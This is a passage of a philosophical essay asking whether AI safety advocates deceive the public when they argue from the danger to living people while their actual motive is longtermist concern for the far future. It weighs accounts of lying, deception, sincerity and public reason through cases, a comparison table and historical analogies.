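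If longtermism could tempt people to sacrifice the living, an advocate has a respectable reason to leave it out of a two-minute interview, where she has no time to add warnings. The same danger gives her audience a reason to want to know which influential people believe in longtermism.

Sebo also thinks secrecy is a bigger problem for effective altruism than for utilitarianism, because a moral theory can be true even if nobody should believe it, while a practical project needs people to carry it out. He imagines a club that looks at planets through telescopes but calls itself the string theory club, because string theory may be the foundation of astronomy. New members might feel misled. An AI safety group with longtermist leaders has the opposite problem, since its name accurately describes its daily work but not the theory that may determine what it works on.

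Michael Cholbi objects in *What's wrong with esoteric morality* that a hidden moral theory can't justify benefits and burdens to the people who receive them. Suppose officials delay AI for the sake of future generations, and a patient dies waiting for a drug that AI would have discovered. If they told her the delay was for her own safety, but didn't think her safety was enough to justify it, they never gave her the justification they were relying on.

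### Four cases

These accounts give different answers about four people:

| Case | Definitions of lying and deception | Duty of sincerity | Convergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An advocate mentions only the danger to living people, but thinks this and the value of the future are each enough to justify a law | Not deceptive | Sincere | Acceptable |
| An advocate thinks the danger to living people is real but too small to justify the law by itself | Deceptive if she makes listeners think it is enough | Insincere | Acceptable only if it is enough by the listeners' own reasonable standards |
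| A longtermist denies a longtermist motive when someone asks | A lie | Insincere | The law may still be justified, but she has lied |
| A funder tells a recruit that AI may kill her and doesn't mention that it chooses projects for the sake of the far future | Deceptive if she could reasonably expect the funder to explain its aims | Public reason mostly doesn't apply, because it concerns laws | Public reason mostly doesn't apply |

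An advocate who thinks each reason is sufficient on its own is in the same position as the woman who refuses wine because she is both pregnant and driving. But she may be wrong about this. Neblo points out that people rationalise their motives even to themselves, and a longtermist would find it convenient if the two reasons always supported the same policies. She can check by asking whether people like Nanda, who share her fears about AI but not her philosophy, support the same law.

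An advocate might say "AI could kill you, so we should ban it" and believe that AI could kill her listeners, but think that the danger to their lives isn't enough to justify a ban. She misleads them if she wants them to conclude that it is enough. She could avoid this by calling the danger one of her reasons and saying that she has others.

Whether the convergence view permits her argument depends on why her listeners agree with her. Suppose she expects AI to cure ageing but wants a permanent ban for the sake of future people. One listener supports the ban because he thinks companies have no right to gamble with his life. He has a sufficient reason of his own, and she can appeal to it without sharing all his values. Another supports it because he thinks AI will never produce useful medicine. She believes he is mistaken, and she benefits from his mistake. Gaus asks what people could endorse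 after sufficient deliberation, and this listener might change his mind if she told him what she expects. So the convergence view gives her more freedom to argue from people's values than from their factual errors.

Lifland was uneasy about advocates who don't know whether the danger to living people is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar example. Michael convinces Gertrude that a bridge is safe, although he has no idea what condition it is in, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Under the traditional definition, Michael didn't deceive her, because he didn't believe that the bridge was unsafe. The philosopher Thomas Carson's broader definition covers anyone who intentionally causes a false belief without believing it to be true. Under that definition, an advocate who assures people that their own safety justifies a law, without having worked out whether it does, could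 be deceiving them if it turns out not to.

If a longtermist says "No, the far future has nothing to do with it" when asked about her reasons, she is lying. She could also mislead by saying "I'm not a longtermist" to someone she knows is asking about the modest version of longtermism, when she means only that she rejects the strong version. Saying "I'd rather talk about the evidence" is different, because the questioner can see that she hasn't answered.

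People's reasons change, as Zabel said hers had, so an old forum post doesn't prove that a later denial is a lie. Most of the quotations that Gleiberman and Torres rely on show people choosing what to emphasise, not denying a motive. The closest either comes to alleging a false denial is Torres's suspicion, offered without evidence, that lack of space wasn't MacAskill's real reason for leaving digital people out of his book.

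*Lying, deception, and related concepts*, by Carson, distinguishes withholding information from deceiving. But Mahon quotes him as saying that withholding can amount to deception when there is "a clear expectation, promise, and/or professional obligation" to provide the information. A financial adviser who recommends a fund without mentioning her commission may say nothing false, but her client is relying on her to mention it. Similarly, a recruit who asks a funder for career advice can reasonably expect to hear what the funder hopes that career will achieve.

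A voter deciding whether to believe an estimated 5% risk of disaster is in a different position from a recruit or donor. He can compare the figure with other estimates and hear opponents' criticisms of it. If he then supports a law, he can read it. A recruit may give up another career and spend years on projects that the funder selects, while a donor gives money for a charity to spend. They are trusting the funder's or charity's future decisions, so its aims are part of what they are agreeing to.

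The recruit will probably learn of those aims eventually, because her colleagues will discuss them, but by then she may have retrained and turned down other jobs. Zabel worries about introducing recruits to effective altruism first. That worry applies equally to recruiting someone by warning her about her own death, if the funder would later expect her to put the far future first.

### What a hidden aim predicts

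Suppose an engineer tells a town that its dam has a 5% chance of bursting, but she cares most about the salmon that can't get past it. If her estimate is right, the residents are in danger whatever her motive. But they could remove the danger by either repairing or demolishing the dam. They would prefer repairs because they need the reservoir, while she will want demolition and may be too quick to find fault with every repair plan. If they knew she cared most about the salmon, they would get a second opinion on the repairs.

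The critics' best point is that even if advocates have never said anything false, their motives can help predict what they will do when the interests of living people and people in the far future diverge. A voter who supported a pause in AI development to save his own life, for example, would want to know whether the people in charge would prolong it for the sake of future generations.

Rawls gives a historical example of an agreement that lasts only while both sides need it. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, Catholics and Protestants sometimes tolerated each other only to keep the peace, and either side would have imposed its own faith if it had got its way. Their public arguments for toleration were a poor guide to what they would do with more power. To reassure people who have the same worry about them, AI safety advocates have to explain what they would do after winning, because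 another true statement about the danger wouldn't address that worry.

The best reply is that an advocate's motive can't make her estimate of the risk false. It may give listeners a reason to check the estimate, but they have to do that by looking at the evidence. In *The Trouble with Being Earnest*, Elizabeth Markovits (2006) warns that a preoccupation with sincerity can distract citizens from factual claims. In *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, Matthew Chrisman accepts that sincerity is valuable but doesn't want it to be our only concern about public debate.

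A debate in Virginia in 1784 and 1785 shows that people can argue about a policy without settling anyone's motives. Patrick Henry wanted the state to support the Anglican Church. As Rawls reads him, he argued that Christian knowledge would restrain people's vices and preserve the peace, not that it was good in itself. James Madison answered that an orderly society didn't need an established church, and that colonies such as Pennsylvania had prospered without one. His answer worked equally well whether Henry cared most about public order or about saving souls.

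Campaigners in other fields also routinely appeal to what their audience values, as when an animal advocate talks to meat-eaters about heart health. That makes it unfair to condemn AI safety advocates alone, but it doesn't show that the practice is harmless. Neblo cites research suggesting that politicians often decide which policy they want and then use polls to find the most effective justification for it. He thinks this is one reason the duty to give public reasons does so little to restrain them.

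Advocates and voters can deal with part of the problem without knowing one another's motives. Rawls recommends that people who doubt each other's commitment to shared political values explain their deeper beliefs and show how these support those values. A longtermist could do this by saying when she would end a pause and why, and voters could ask for those conditions to be written into the law. If the law instead lets an agency decide when the pause ends, voters rely on its staff's judgement much as donors rely on a charity's, and they have a similar claim to know what the staff are trying to achieve.
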